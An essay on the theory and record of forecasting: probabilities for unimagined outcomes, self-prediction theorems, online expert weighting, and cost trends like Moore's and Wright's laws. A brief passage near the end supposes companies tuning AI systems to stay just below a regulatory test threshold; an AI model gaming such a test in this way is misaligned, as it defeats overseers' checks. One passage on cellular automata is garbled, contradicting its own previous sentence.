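In *The Principle of Optimism*, Deutsch describes how he thinks people should act when they can't know the odds. When President Kennedy argued for the Moon landing in 1962, he said that the rocket would need alloys that nobody had invented. Deutsch writes that until far into the project, nobody could predict the probability of success, because it depended on undiscovered solutions to unknown problems. In his view, people could still reasonably expect to succeed, since no law of nature ruled it out. He also warns against reading "hard"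 as "unlikely", because mathematicians solve hard problems all the time and may never solve an easy one that bores them.

The same chapter contains a story that fits his view less well. A condemned prisoner wins a year's reprieve by promising to teach the king's horse to talk. He explains that a lot can happen in a year. The king might die, or the horse might die, or the horse might talk. Deutsch adds other ways out and comments that even if each is unlikely, it takes only one. This is reasoning about probability. If the prisoner had fifty independent ways out, each with a 2% chance, the chance that at least one would work would be 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. The prisoner cannot supply the real numbers, but his hope depends on having many ways out, each with some chance of working.

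### Kauffman's unlistable uses

The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman has argued that nobody could list such possibilities even in principle. In *No entailing laws, but enablement in the evolution of the biosphere*, Longo, Montévil and Kauffman (2012) contrast evolution with physics, where researchers first define a phase space, the set of all states a system could be in, and then write laws for how the system moves through it. In evolution the set itself keeps changing, because a part of an organism can acquire a new use. They argue that these uses are indefinite and have no natural order, so no algorithm can list them.

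Some early fish, for example, had lungs that helped them get oxygen. The air inside also happened to affect how well they floated, and the lungs later evolved into swim bladders, which fish use to control their depth. Kauffman finds the same pattern in the economy. His example in *Beyond Reductionism Twice* (2013) is an engine block that somebody used as a vehicle's chassis. *Is There a 4th Law for Non-Ergodic Systems* (2022) adds that a person who has seen an engine block used as a paperweight cannot deduce that it can also crack coconuts.

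Scientific American's *The Limits of Scientific Prediction*, which gives the fish example, concludes, as Deutsch does, that there seems to be no basis for meaningful odds without a full list of the possible outcomes.

However, a forecaster can choose how finely to divide the outcomes. "Fish will evolve an organ for controlling their depth, or they won't" covers every case, whether or not anyone can list the possible organs. Every occurrence forecast can be divided into two outcomes in this way. Kauffman's argument rules out one method of finding their probabilities, which is to list all the routes to an outcome and add up their chances. Other evidence may still help to estimate them. Longo and colleagues mention that octopuses and vertebrates independently evolved strikingly similar eyes. A biologist who knew how useful it is to detect light might have expected eyes to evolve without being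 able to describe the steps.

### An entry for "something else"

Forecasters often want more detail than a two-entry list provides, and then the difficulty returns. The probabilities on a complete list must add up to 1, so if a forecaster gives 0.9 to one explanation and 0.1 to another, nothing is left for an idea that turns up later. Giving the new idea a probability of zero would make things worse. Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising probabilities, multiplies the old probability by a measure of how well the evidence fits, so the new idea would stay at zero whatever the evidence.

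The usual repair is a catch-all, an extra entry for "something else". Imagine a nineteenth-century physicist who wants to know what keeps the sun hot. She gives 0.9 to the theory that the sun is slowly contracting under its own gravity, and 0.1 to something else. Geologists then find evidence that the Earth is much older than contraction would allow. She thinks there was only a 5% chance of such evidence if the contraction theory is right. If *x* is the chance of the evidence given "something else", her new probability for the catch-all is

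0.1*x* / (0.1*x* + 0.9 × 0.05).

| Chance of the evidence given "something else" (*x*) | New probability of "something else" |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 53% |
| 1 | 69% |

She has no good way to choose *x*. Nuclear fusion, the true source of the sun's energy, makes a very old sun likely and a weaker source would not, but she has conceived of neither. Deutsch makes a similar complaint in a passage quoted in *The Worldview of David Deutsch*. He argues that "The sun is powered by nuclear fusion" is an explanation, but its negation explains nothing. Defenders of Bayesian methods answer that the negation stands for all the rival explanations together. That is true, but to calculate *x* they would have to average over those rivals, including the ones nobody has thought of.

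The size of the catch-all, which was 0.1 in the example, is easier to set, because people can keep a record of their surprises. Steele and Stefánsson observe in *Beyond Uncertainty* that people can never predict what they will become aware of, but they learn to recognise situations in which they are likely to have missed something. In one of their cases, the Australian authorities released a moth in the 1920s to eat prickly pear, an invasive cactus. The moth wiped out the cactus, but some other species brought to Australia to control pests did harm. A conservationist who knows that record should give "something else" a higher probability when releasing an insect than when choosing between two familiar weedkillers.

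### When a new possibility appears

Suppose a conservationist considers only two outcomes, and gives a probability of 0.6 to the moth eating the cactus and 0.4 to the moth dying out. A colleague then suggests that it might eat native plants instead. Economists and philosophers call this growing awareness. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø 2013) gives the best-known rule for it, under which the possibilities a person already had in mind keep the same probabilities relative to one another. If the conservationist gives the new outcome 0.25, the old ones shrink to 0.45 and 0.30, which are still in the ratio 3 to 2. This reverses ordinary Bayesian learning, in which people strike out possibilities and scale up the rest.

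The rule does not determine the 0.25, which could equally have been 0.02 or 0.8. It is also sometimes wrong about the ratio, and Steele and Stefánsson devote part of their book to counterexamples. In the moth case, the colleague's suggestion should reduce the 0.4 by a larger proportion than the 0.6, because a moth that can live on many plants is less likely to die out.

If the colleague has actually seen the moth feeding on a native plant, the conservationist gets a new idea and new evidence at the same moment, and her revised probabilities reflect both. To cover such cases, *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) proposes a more general rule that combines the change in awareness with ordinary updating.

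All these revisions happen after the surprise, but a forecaster needs a probability beforehand. Karni and Vierø (2014) modelled people who expect to learn of consequences they cannot yet imagine, and showed how their choices could reveal how likely they think such a discovery is. Steele and Stefánsson argue that such expectations require no radical change to standard Bayesian theory. This work answers the objection that giving a probability to the unimagined is incoherent. But a person can be coherent with a probability of either 2% or 40%, so coherence does not show which is better supported.

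### Ranges instead of single numbers

Some forecasters prefer to give a range of probabilities. Let *c* be the chance that something unlisted happens, and let *p* be the probability of the outcome if nothing unlisted does. A forecaster with no idea what the unlisted thing would do can say only that the probability of the outcome lies between

*p*(1 − *c*) and *p*(1 − *c*) + *c*.

If *p* is 0.5 and *c* is 0.2, the range runs from 0.4 to 0.6. If *c* is 0.9, it runs from 0.05 to 0.95. A forecaster who had to give one number might say 0.5 both times, which would hide how much better the first forecast was. The range can also settle a decision. Someone who would fund a research project at any chance of success above 10% can go ahead in the first case, but needs to know more in the second.

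The forecaster still has to choose *c*. A forecaster who instead admits complete ignorance, by giving the whole range from 0 to 1, can never learn from inconclusive evidence. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by the strength of the evidence, and if the odds could be anything from zero to infinity before, they still can be afterwards.

### Estimating the chance of something new

In some cases *c* can come from data. Alan Turing and I. J. Good, who worked together as codebreakers in the Second World War, devised a method now called the Good–Turing estimate. Suppose that a biologist has caught 100 beetles in a wood, and that 12 of them belong to kinds she has caught only once. The estimated chance that her next beetle will be of a new kind is

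(number of kinds seen exactly once) / (number of specimens) = 12/100,

or about 12%.

To see why, we can shuffle the 100 beetles into a random order and look at the last one. It is the first of its kind only if no other beetle in the sample is of that kind, which is true of 12 of the 100. The next catch should have about the same chance of being a new kind. With so small a sample, the estimate could easily be wrong by several percentage points. Even so, the biologist has a well-grounded probability of finding a kind of beetle that she knows nothing about and that perhaps nobody has ever seen, and she did not need a list of the undiscovered kinds to get it.

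Shuffling the catches is valid only if their order does not matter, which requires the sampling process to stay the same. A biologist who moves her traps to another wood, or waits until winter, can no longer rely on the 12%.

The economist Burkhard Schipper (2024), in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*, considers what would follow if research were like this. If a funding agency chose its projects by the same procedure every year, it might reasonably think a familiar result followed by a novelty as likely as the reverse. He studies a family of rules in which the chance of a novelty, after *T* results of *K* different kinds, is

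(α*K* + θ) / (*T* + θ).

A larger θ means the person expected more novelty at the start, and a larger α means past novelties do more to raise the expectation of further ones. Suppose the 100 beetles were of 30 kinds. A rule the mathematician Augustus De Morgan proposed in 1838 corresponds to θ = 1 and α = 0, and puts the chance of a new kind at 1/101, or about 1%. With θ = 1 and α = 0.5, the chance is 16/101, or about 16%. The 12 kinds caught only once favour the second rule, because under De Morgan's there would probably have been only one or two such kinds. When people have few results to go on, though, their answers depend mostly on the θ and α they started with. Schipper treats θ and α as features of a person's own beliefs, which an observer could work out from that person's choices.

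Deutsch and those who agree with him would say that creating knowledge breaks the assumption of an unchanging process. The beetles are already in the wood, and catching one does not alter the others, whereas a discovery changes what people can discover next and where they choose to look. Deutsch made this objection to Walker when they discussed the philosopher Nick Bostrom's comparison of inventing to drawing balls from an urn, where drawing a black ball would destroy civilisation. Deutsch replied that every white ball people draw reduces the number of black ones, because knowledge makes them better able to cope with dangers they have not met yet. A calculation that treats the urn's contents as fixed is therefore wrong.

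The objection is sound, so the beetle example refutes only the simpler argument that nobody can give a probability to what nobody has conceived. It does not refute Deutsch's own sentence, which covers only what new knowledge will significantly affect. Whether such probabilities can be given for research depends on how fast the research process changes. If a tenth of a laboratory's projects have produced something unplanned each year for twenty years, and its staff, methods and budget are much the same, there is good reason to expect roughly a tenth next year. There is very little reason to expect the same in fifty years, when the laboratory may be using instruments that its own discoveries made possible.

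The estimate is also limited even for beetles, because it gives the chance of finding a new kind but not how much that kind will matter. The 12% is the same whether the new beetle is a curiosity or a pest that kills the trees.

### The odds people accept when they act

Max Daniel, who defended long-range forecasts against Masrani, held that people cannot avoid quantifying their uncertainty, according to the summary in Masrani's *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives*. A commenter on *David Deutsch on How To Think About The Future* argued for this with a forced bet. Suppose you have to bet on a statement at odds someone else sets, but you can pick the side. As they vary the odds, you will at some point switch sides, and that point reveals your probability. For example, suppose a ticket pays £100 if a cure is found by 2040. If you would rather buy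 than sell it at any price below £30, and rather sell than buy it at any price above £30, you are acting as though the chance of a cure were 30%.

The argument shows that a person under pressure will produce a number, but not that any evidence supports it. Without that pressure, people might buy the ticket only below £10, sell it only above £60, and decline to trade in between, which corresponds to a range rather than a single number.

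Most real choices reveal even less. Someone who cares only about the average return and spends £1 million on research that would be worth £20 million if it succeeded is acting as though the chance of success were at least 5%, but the choice doesn't show whether they would put it at 6% or 90%. Deutsch is right that the people who voted for the Moon project did not need to calculate a probability, but they did need to think success was likely enough to justify the cost. A voter who put the chance at one in a million would have had a good reason to spend the money on something else.

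## What mathematics proves about the limits of prediction

Since Popper wrote his formal proof about self-prediction, philosophers and computer scientists have proved several related theorems. Some of them hold however much data and computing power a forecaster has. Each theorem applies only to forecasts that meet its assumptions.

### A predictor that tries to predict itself

Popper credited part of his proof in *The Open Universe* to the computing pioneer Alan Turing. The proof concerns an ideal predictor, either a person or a machine, that knows the laws of nature, has whatever facts it needs and never makes a mistake. But the predictor is physical, so it needs time to calculate, and it must state its answer explicitly.

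The main idea is that such a predictor cannot predict all its own results before it produces them. To predict everything it will have worked out by noon, it must allow for all the calculating it will do before noon, including its work on this prediction. Tristram Shandy, the narrator of Laurence Sterne's novel, has a similar problem, because after a year of writing his autobiography he has covered only the first day of his life.

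In a simplified version of the argument, suppose the predictor needs *r* seconds to work out one second of its own activity. After *t* seconds it has worked out the first *t*/*r* seconds, so it can predict what it will do next only if *r* is less than 1. To be that fast, it would need a shortcut through its own calculations, and it would then have to predict the shortcut too.

Popper concluded that no predictor can predict its own future results, because it would get the answer too late for it to count as a prediction. He extended this argument to societies by treating a group of people who exchange predictions as one large predictor.

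Critics have found gaps in the reasoning. *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability* (Rummens and Cuypers, 2009) examines three arguments from a 1950 paper in which Popper first tried to prove the point. Rummens and Cuypers find that two of them depend on how little a predictor can know about itself, which leaves open whether a better-informed predictor could succeed. The third uses Kurt Gödel's theorem that a consistent system of arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Popper inferred that a computer cannot predict whether it will later be able to settle a question about the consistency of its own information. Rummens and Cuypers answer that an engineer could build a computer that responds to every mathematical question with an error message, and that this computer could easily predict its response. They add that Popper seems to have admitted that his arguments were not fully convincing.

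Even if the proof is sound, a predictor can know a good deal about its own future. On Tuesday, a payroll computer can report that it will print 500 payslips on Friday, which is an occurrence forecast. A content forecast would give the amounts on the payslips, but the computer can't report those without calculating them, and then it has produced the results early rather than predicted them. Another, faster computer could calculate the amounts first. A whole society has no outside predictor like this, which is why Popper's extension of the argument to societies matters.

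### The box that does the opposite

A forecast can also fail because announcing it changes the outcome. The philosopher Jenann Ismael's *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (2019) describes a box with a red light and a green light that any competent hobbyist could build. If someone feeds it the prediction that it will flash green, it flashes red, and vice versa.

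The box seems to conflict with the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace's 1814 claim that an intellect that knew all the forces in nature and the positions of all its parts could calculate the entire future. Suppose such an intellect has to tell the box what the box will do. Rummens and Cuypers reduce the problem to two equations. Let *P* be the prediction and *A* the action, each either 0 or 1. A correct prediction requires *P* = *A*, but the box's wiring makes *A* = not-*P*. Together these give *P* = not-*P*, which has no solution.

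Being faster or knowing more does not help the intellect, as long as it must announce its prediction early enough for the box to react. It may know exactly what the box will do and still be unable to announce it correctly. If it knows that it will announce 0, it also knows that the box will do 1. Announcing 1 instead would also be wrong, because the box would then do 0.

Ismael uses the puzzle to argue that a universe can be deterministic, with each state fixing all later ones, and yet contain no perfect predictor. Laplace's intellect had to know the position of everything, but someone inside the universe can collect facts forever without learning that nothing is left to find, and one undiscovered body could change the outcome. Relativity also limits prediction, because events happening now almost a light-hour away might affect what the box does an hour from now, and no signal from them can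 have arrived yet.

Syrakos (2024), in *Free will and the paradox of predictability*, thinks this explanation misses the point. In his version, the intellect announces its prediction by pressing a green or a red button, and the green button is wired to the red bulb. He argues that the puzzle shows only that nobody can predict something while acting to make the prediction false. He agrees with Popper, however, that no physical system can predict itself perfectly. The dispute matters to philosophers of free will but makes little difference to forecasters, because on either account the box defeats only predictions that reach it. A forecaster can avoid the problem by sealing the prediction in an envelope.

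Michael Scriven's *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965) describes a chooser who can defy a prediction even when it is sealed in an envelope. This chooser wants above all to prove the predictor wrong, knows all the data the predictor has, and can work out what they imply. If the data correctly implied that the chooser would pick a certain option, the chooser would work this out and pick another. So the data must imply either a false prediction or none.

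Scriven recognized that the chooser can defeat precise predictions but may not be able to defeat vaguer ones. With a hundred options, for example, a forecaster can be fairly confident that the chooser will not pick the hundredth. He also saw a limit to how many predictors one chooser can defeat. If ten people each name a different one of ten options, one of them will be right.

Ismael thinks forecasters can ignore a forecast's effect on what it predicts when they forecast the tides in New Zealand, but not when they forecast elections or share prices, because voters and investors read forecasts. The effect can also help a forecast come true, as when a respected analyst's optimism pushes up a share price.

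A published forecast can be right even when people react against it. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, worked out when this is possible. Suppose that if a pollster publishes a forecast that a candidate will win a share *p* of the vote, some supporters relax and stay at home, and the candidate actually wins

*f*(*p*) = 0.7 − 0.4*p*.

A forecast of 60% leads to a result of 46%, but a forecast of 50% leads to a result of 50%, so it is self-consistent. At least one self-consistent forecast exists whenever the result changes smoothly with the forecast and both lie between 0 and 1. This is because the curve of *f* starts at or above the line where the result equals the forecast and ends at or below it, so it must meet the line somewhere. The box has no self-consistent forecast because it jumps straight from one light to the other.

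To use this result, a forecaster has to know how people will react to the forecast. A pollster may learn that from past elections. Announcing that a cure for a disease is ten years away could attract money to the research or persuade rivals to leave the field. The forecaster will rarely have a record of similar announcements to learn from.

### Wolpert's theorem

David Wolpert's *Physical limits of inference* (2007) gives a more general result that does not need an uncooperative box. Wolpert noticed that predicting, observing and remembering share a mathematical structure, and that anything that does them is part of the universe it describes. He concluded that Laplace was wrong "in a limited sense", even about a universe with no chaos or quantum randomness.

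He gives a simpler version of the argument in a later review, *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (Wolpert 2017). It starts with the set of all possible histories of the universe. In each history, someone sets up a device to answer a yes-or-no question, and the device gives an answer. The device "infers" a quantity if, for every value the quantity could have, there is a way of setting up the device that guarantees a right answer on whether the quantity has that value. Here is a device that infers the weather in a universe with only three possible histories:

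| History | Question put to the device | Answer | Weather at noon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Will it be clear? | Yes | Clear |
| 2 | Will it be cloudy? | No | Clear |
| 3 | Will it be clear? | No | Cloudy |

Under this definition, a device can infer something even by being right by accident. Wolpert's theorem is that every device still fails to infer something. The proof uses the question "Will your answer be no?", which the device gets wrong whether it answers yes or no. This is a question about the universe like any other, because the device's answer is a physical event, such as a thought in a brain or a word on a screen.

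The theorem makes no assumption about the laws of physics or the device's computing power. It applies even if the device gives its answer after the event, and even if somebody has already told it the outcome. This generality weakens the theorem as an argument about forecasting, because a limit that applies equally to yesterday's weather and tomorrow's gives no special reason to think that the future can't be predicted.

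A second device can often answer a question that the first cannot. In *The Open Universe*, an article that shares its title with Popper's book, Ismael imagines a computer that stores every known fact and has to say whether the word it is about to display is "no". It cannot answer correctly, but any other computer could, and so could this one at any other time.

A team of devices cannot cover everything either, even if a supervisor sends each question to a device that can handle it. The team and its supervisor together make up one larger device, and the theorem applies to that device too. Popper similarly treats a society as a single predictor.

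Wolpert also proved that two independent devices cannot each infer the other's answers. Two devices are independent if any setup of one is compatible with any setup of the other. Suppose Bob and Alice are two such devices, and we ask Bob whether Alice will answer yes and Alice whether Bob will answer no. If Bob is right, their answers are the same, and if Alice is right, their answers are different, so one of them must be wrong. So in a group of independent devices, at most one can infer all the others. This limits rivals who try to predict each other, such as two trading firms, but one of them can still be a much better predictor than the other.

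### A sequence that defeats any given program

The theorems so far depend on questions about the predictor or on things that react to it. The diagonal argument, from the theory of computation, concerns the ordinary task of predicting the next digit in a sequence of zeros and ones.

The computer scientist Shane Legg (2018), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, gives a short version. The predictor can be any computer program that reads the digits so far and always produces a guess about the next one. It may have unlimited time and memory. To defeat it, run the program before any digit has appeared, see what it guesses, and make the first digit the opposite. Give it that digit, see what it guesses next, and write down the opposite again. If *p*(*x*₁…*x*ₙ) is the program's guess after *n* digits, the rule is

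*x*ₙ₊₁ = 1 − *p*(*x*₁…*x*ₙ).

The program is wrong about every digit. A computer can generate the sequence, because the rule only requires running the predictor and reversing its output.

Suppose, for example, that a predictor first guesses 0 and then always guesses that the last digit will repeat. Reversing each guess produces the sequence 1, 0, 1, 0, and so on. A program that checks for alternating digits will predict this sequence easily, but reversing that program's guesses produces a different sequence, which it fails to predict.

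A program that gives probabilities has the same problem. The rule then picks whichever digit the program assigns the lower probability, and the program does no better than a coin toss.

More encouragingly, Legg also proved that every sequence a program can generate has some predictor that gets it right, since a predictor can contain the generating program. If a sequence's complexity is the length of the shortest program that generates it, then for any level of complexity, a single predictor can eventually learn every sequence up to that level. Such a predictor must be about as complex as the most complex sequences it can handle, so no short program can learn every sequence that programs can generate. Predicting the real world may require learning far fewer of them, though.

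### Why Solomonoff induction does not escape

Solomonoff induction, a theoretical method that Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, learns every sequence that a computer can generate. In its simplest form, it gives some initial weight to every probability rule that a computer could follow, then shifts weight towards the rules that gave higher probabilities to what happened. Some researchers have called it a solution to the philosophical problem of how anyone can learn about the future from the past.

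*Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) describes two conditions that the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in 1963 a universal method of prediction should meet: it should eventually detect every pattern that a computer could generate, and a computer should be able to carry it out. The diagonal argument shows that no method meets both, because if a computer could carry out the method, a computer could also generate the sequence that defeats it. Solomonoff's method detects every such pattern, but no computer can carry it out.

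Solomonoff's defenders often reply that a computer can at least approximate his method. His better-known version starts from a wider class of programs, including some that may stop producing digits, and a computer can approximate the underlying probabilities from below, with estimates that never get worse. But Sterkenburg shows that this isn't true of the predictions, which are ratios of those probabilities. The estimates of a prediction eventually converge, although a later estimate may be worse than an earlier one. Anyone who needs a forecast by a deadline must decide when to stop calculating. If a computer can follow their stopping rule, the whole procedure is an ordinary program, and the diagonal argument applies again. Sterkenburg concludes that there can be no universal prediction method.

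This result rules out a method that works on every computable sequence, but forecasters rarely need one. To make a sequence that defeats a program, somebody runs the program and contradicts its predictions. Most of nature doesn't work against predictions this way, but some people do. For example, senders of junk mail who have a copy of the filter can test messages on it until one gets through.

### Forecasting the outline of an unpredictable system

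Some systems are computationally irreducible, which means that nobody can find their exact state after a million steps any faster than by working through the steps. Mathematicians have also proved that forecasters can still predict some things about such systems.

The physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld showed in 2004 that this is a mistake. They studied the 256 simplest cellular automata, rows of cells that are each on or off. At every step, a fixed rule determines each cell's next state from its current state and those of its two neighbours. They grouped neighbouring cells into blocks, kept only some of the information about each block, and looked for a simpler rule that the blocks followed exactly. They found one for 240 of the 256 automata. One of the 240 can carry out any computation that a computer can, so there is no general shortcut for predicting its details.

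The automaton called rule 146 shows how this works. A cell is on at the next step if it and both its neighbours are on now, or if it is off and exactly one neighbour is on. From most starting points the result looks like noise. But a forecaster can divide the row into blocks of three cells and record only whether each block is completely on. Checking the possible cases shows that three neighbouring cells can all be on only if the same three cells, and one more on each side, were all on a step earlier. After three steps, then, a block is completely on only if it and the blocks on either side were completely on at the start. The forecaster can therefore tell from the starting row which blocks will be completely on after 3,000 steps, without running a simulation.

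In this example, the forecaster can predict whether a block is completely on but gets no help predicting how many cells are on, which somebody might want to know. The rule determines which coarse features are easy to forecast, and these may not be the useful ones.

The philosopher Mark Bedau treats patterns like those in Schelling's model of neighbourhoods as essentially unpredictable, because the only way to find them is to simulate each step. Lohse replies that this would rule out much of what scientists ordinarily call prediction. A simulation can predict a real neighbourhood only if the model resembles it in all the ways that matter, which researchers have to check separately.

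### Doing nearly as well as the best expert

A different kind of guarantee requires no knowledge of how the system works. Suppose *N* experts each give a probability for an event every day, and a forecaster publishes a weighted average of these. Once the outcome is known, everyone receives a loss between 0 and 1, such as the Brier score. The forecaster then multiplies each expert's weight by *e*^(−*η* × loss), where *η* is a small positive number, so experts with higher losses count for less.

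Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi and Gábor Lugosi give the standard proof in *Prediction, Learning, and Games* (2006). Start every weight at 1, so that the total is *N*. After *T* days the total is at least as large as the best expert's weight, which is *e*^(−*ηL*\*), where *L*\* is that expert's total loss. But each day's loss to the forecaster goes with a fall in the total weight, and if the forecaster's losses add up to *L*, the total is at most *N* × *e*^(−*ηL* + *η*²*T*/8). Combining the two limits gives

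*L* − *L*\* ≤ (ln *N*)/*η* + *ηT*/8.

The best choice of *η* is √(8 ln *N* / *T*). Dividing by *T* then shows that the forecaster's average loss exceeds the best expert's by at most

√(ln *N* / (2*T*)).

With ten experts and 1,000 days, that is about 0.034. The bound holds for every possible sequence of events, including one chosen by an opponent who knows the forecaster's method.

This result is consistent with the diagonal argument, because an enemy can make the forecaster do badly only by making every expert do badly too. Suppose the enemy always brings about whichever event the forecaster called less likely, and the loss is the distance between the forecast probability and the outcome. The forecaster then loses at least 0.5 every day. Because the forecaster is never far behind the best expert, even the best of the ten must have lost at least 0.466 a day on average over the 1,000 days.

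The guarantee is stronger if the loss is instead the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Sterkenburg's chapter includes a proof that the total excess loss then never exceeds a constant, however long the sequence. For 1,000 experts who start with equal weights, the constant is about 10 in base-2 logarithms, or at most about a thousandth of a unit a day over 10,000 days.

These guarantees are only relative to the best expert. If no expert has thought of what happens, the forecaster can do as badly as they do. The guarantees also require many forecasts whose results arrive in time to adjust the weights. With ten experts and only ten results, the first bound is 0.34, which is useless for Brier scores because someone who always says 0.5 never scores worse than 0.25. A person forecasting discoveries decades ahead may not see ten results in a career.

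### Predicting the winner without the moves

People can sometimes predict how a process will end but not how it will get there. The writer and mathematician Vernor Vinge argued that nobody can foresee in detail what minds much greater than ours would do. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrates this with chess. If you could always predict where a much stronger program would move, you could play as well as it does by making those moves yourself. Because you play worse, you cannot always predict its moves, but you can still be almost certain that it will beat you.

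Chess players even have a formula for this. Under the Elo rating system, a player rated *D* points above an opponent has an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A lead of 400 points gives 0.91. The formula contains nothing about openings or tactics, only the results of earlier games.

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy generalized the chess argument in *Unpredictability of AI* (2020). He argued that people cannot precisely and consistently predict everything a system smarter than they are will do to reach its goals, even if they know the goals. The claim rules out only complete and precise prediction. A beginner can still often predict that a chess program will recapture a queen. Someone with a copy of the program can predict all its moves by running it, although the copy then computes the moves for them.

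Yampolskiy accepts that people may be able to predict where such a system will end up. This is easy in chess because the rules define winning, everyone knows the program is trying to win, and there is a long record of games. A company that gives a new AI system an open-ended task may have none of these. The company may also care how the system completes the task, and would want to know what it was going to sacrifice, whereas a chess player does not mind how many pawns the program gives up to win.

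### Which questions the theorems cover

Scriven compared his result with Gödel's theorem. Gödel showed that each sufficiently strong and consistent system of axioms leaves some formula unproved. Adding axioms can prove that formula, but the new system leaves another unproved. The theorems about prediction are similar in that, for any given predictor, there is a question on which it fails. Wolpert and Legg construct that question from the predictor's own answers, while the box and Scriven's chooser act on the prediction itself.

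None of the theorems shows that it is impossible to predict whether solar panels will cost half as much in 2035, whether anyone will cure a disease by 2040, or whether an AI system will pass a certain test next year. Manufacturers, for example, do not set their prices to prove a particular forecaster wrong. Anyone who cites the theorems against such a forecast has to show that the outcome depends on the forecast in the required way. That is sometimes possible. If a government announces which test result will trigger regulation, for instance, companies may adjust their systems to stay just below it.

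But the theorems also apply beyond artificial puzzles. Gödel's unprovable formula was of interest only as an example, but mathematicians later found that the usual axioms can neither prove nor disprove the continuum hypothesis, a conjecture about the sizes of infinite sets that they had been trying to settle since the nineteenth century. Some questions that matter to governments may likewise be beyond every available method. To find out which, people have to check how each kind of forecast has turned out.

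## The record of forecasting prices, output and other measured quantities

Quantity forecasts have the longest record to check, and Moore's law is the most famous. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip maker Intel, forecast that the number of components on a chip would double every year for ten years. In 1975 he lengthened the doubling time to two years, and chip makers kept roughly to that pace for decades. To do so they needed inventions that Moore had not described, such as transistors built as upright fins and, later, a way to print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light.

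Moore could leave the inventions out because the number of components on a chip reflects the combined effect of many improvements. A forecaster can estimate their usual combined effect without knowing what any of them will be. Averaging makes the total easier to predict than each improvement. Suppose that 100 independent improvements of similar expected size contribute to a year's progress, and that each typically differs from its expected size by 100%. Their total will typically differ from its expected size by only 10%. Real progress is less regular, partly because events such as a shortage of materials can affect a whole industry at once. Chip makers also planned their products around Moore's law, so the forecast probably contributed to the progress it predicted.

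Individual capabilities often improve in jumps. M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, studied about 1.74 million records of electronic components from distributors' catalogues. For 29 capabilities, such as the clock speed of memory chips, they identified the years in which the best products on sale improved by more than about 26%. Of these bursts of progress, 77.8% lasted a single year. They then tried to forecast the next jumps in 204 capabilities. Forecasts that used data on rival manufacturers and the range of products on sale were no better than forecasts made from each capability's own history. A forecaster may therefore be able to predict roughly how much a component will improve in a decade, but not the year of the next big improvement.

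### Moore's law and Wright's law

Researchers now use "Moore's law" for any technology whose cost falls by a constant percentage each year. If the cost today is *C*₀, then after *t* years it is

*C*₀ × *e*^(−*gt*),

where *g* is the rate of fall.

Wright's law relates cost to experience instead of time. In 1936 Theodore Wright, who studied the cost of making aeroplanes, proposed that cost falls by a constant percentage each time the total number ever made doubles. If *Q* is that total, the cost is proportional to

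*Q*^(−*w*),

where a larger *w* means faster learning. As *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) points out, Wright considered only better ways of manufacturing a fixed design. Later researchers applied the formula to products whose designs kept changing. In Popper's terms both "laws" are trends.

Wright's law and Moore's law give the same forecast if output grows at a steady rate, as the researcher Devendra Sahal pointed out. According to *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition*, the cost of battery packs has fallen by 28% with every doubling of total output, and production has grown by 60% a year. Growth of 60% is about two thirds of a doubling, so under Wright's law the cost would fall by about 20% a year, and a constant yearly percentage fall is what Moore's law predicts.

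The laws have different implications for policy. If Wright's law describes the cause, a government can make solar panels cheaper sooner by buying more of them. If costs instead fall with time, it could wait and let others pay. Past data seldom show which is right, because the output of most technologies on record has grown roughly exponentially, and in that case both laws predict similar declines in cost.

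### Testing the laws on past data

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared six such formulas on 62 technologies, with 10 to 39 years of data on each. They used hindcasting, which means forecasting from only the data available up to some past year, then comparing the forecasts with what happened. Wright's law did best, and Moore's law was close behind. A formula that combined the two fitted the past well but forecast so badly that the researchers left it out of the final comparison.

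Wright's law had an advantage in this test. It predicts cost from output, and the researchers supplied the actual output, which a real forecaster would also have had to predict. Even so, the gain was small, and *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that when one law's forecast was wrong, the other's was usually wrong in the same direction and by a similar amount.

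Using data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues forecast that electricity from household solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a typical error of a factor of two either way. For 2030 they forecast 2 cents, with a typical error of about a factor of five. Even with errors this large, such a forecast can help a government choose between solar power and a fuel whose price has no downward trend.

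### How the error grows

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how far forecasts from Moore's law should miss. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift. If *y* is the natural logarithm of the cost, then

*y* next year = *y* this year + *μ* + *n*.

The drift *μ* is the average yearly change, and *n* is a random shock with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of *K*. The cost does not tend to return to its old path after a shock, so each shock affects all later years.

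A forecaster who has seen *m* yearly changes can take their average as an estimate of *μ*, and extend it for *t* years. The forecast then has two sources of error:

- **Future shocks.** The cost will receive *t* more shocks, each with variance *K*². If they are independent, their sum has variance *K*²*t*.
- **A wrong estimate of the drift.** The average of *m* changes has variance *K*²/*m*. The forecaster repeats the same mistake in each of the *t* years, which multiplies the error by *t* and its variance by *t*². The result is *K*²*t*²/*m*.

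The first depends on future shocks and the second on past ones, so they are independent and their variances add:

*K*²(*t* + *t*²/*m*).

Suppose that the logarithm of a technology's cost has fallen by an average of 0.10 a year over 20 yearly changes, with *K* = 0.15. Ten years ahead, the median forecast is *e*^(−1), or 37% of today's cost. The variance is 0.15² × (10 + 100/20), or 0.3375, which makes the standard deviation 0.58. A 95% range extends 1.96 standard deviations either way, from about 12% to 115% of today's cost. The same calculation for other horizons gives:

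| Years ahead | Median cost (% of today's) | 95% range | Share of variance from the drift estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 67% to 122% | 5% |
| 5 | 61% | 29% to 126% | 20% |
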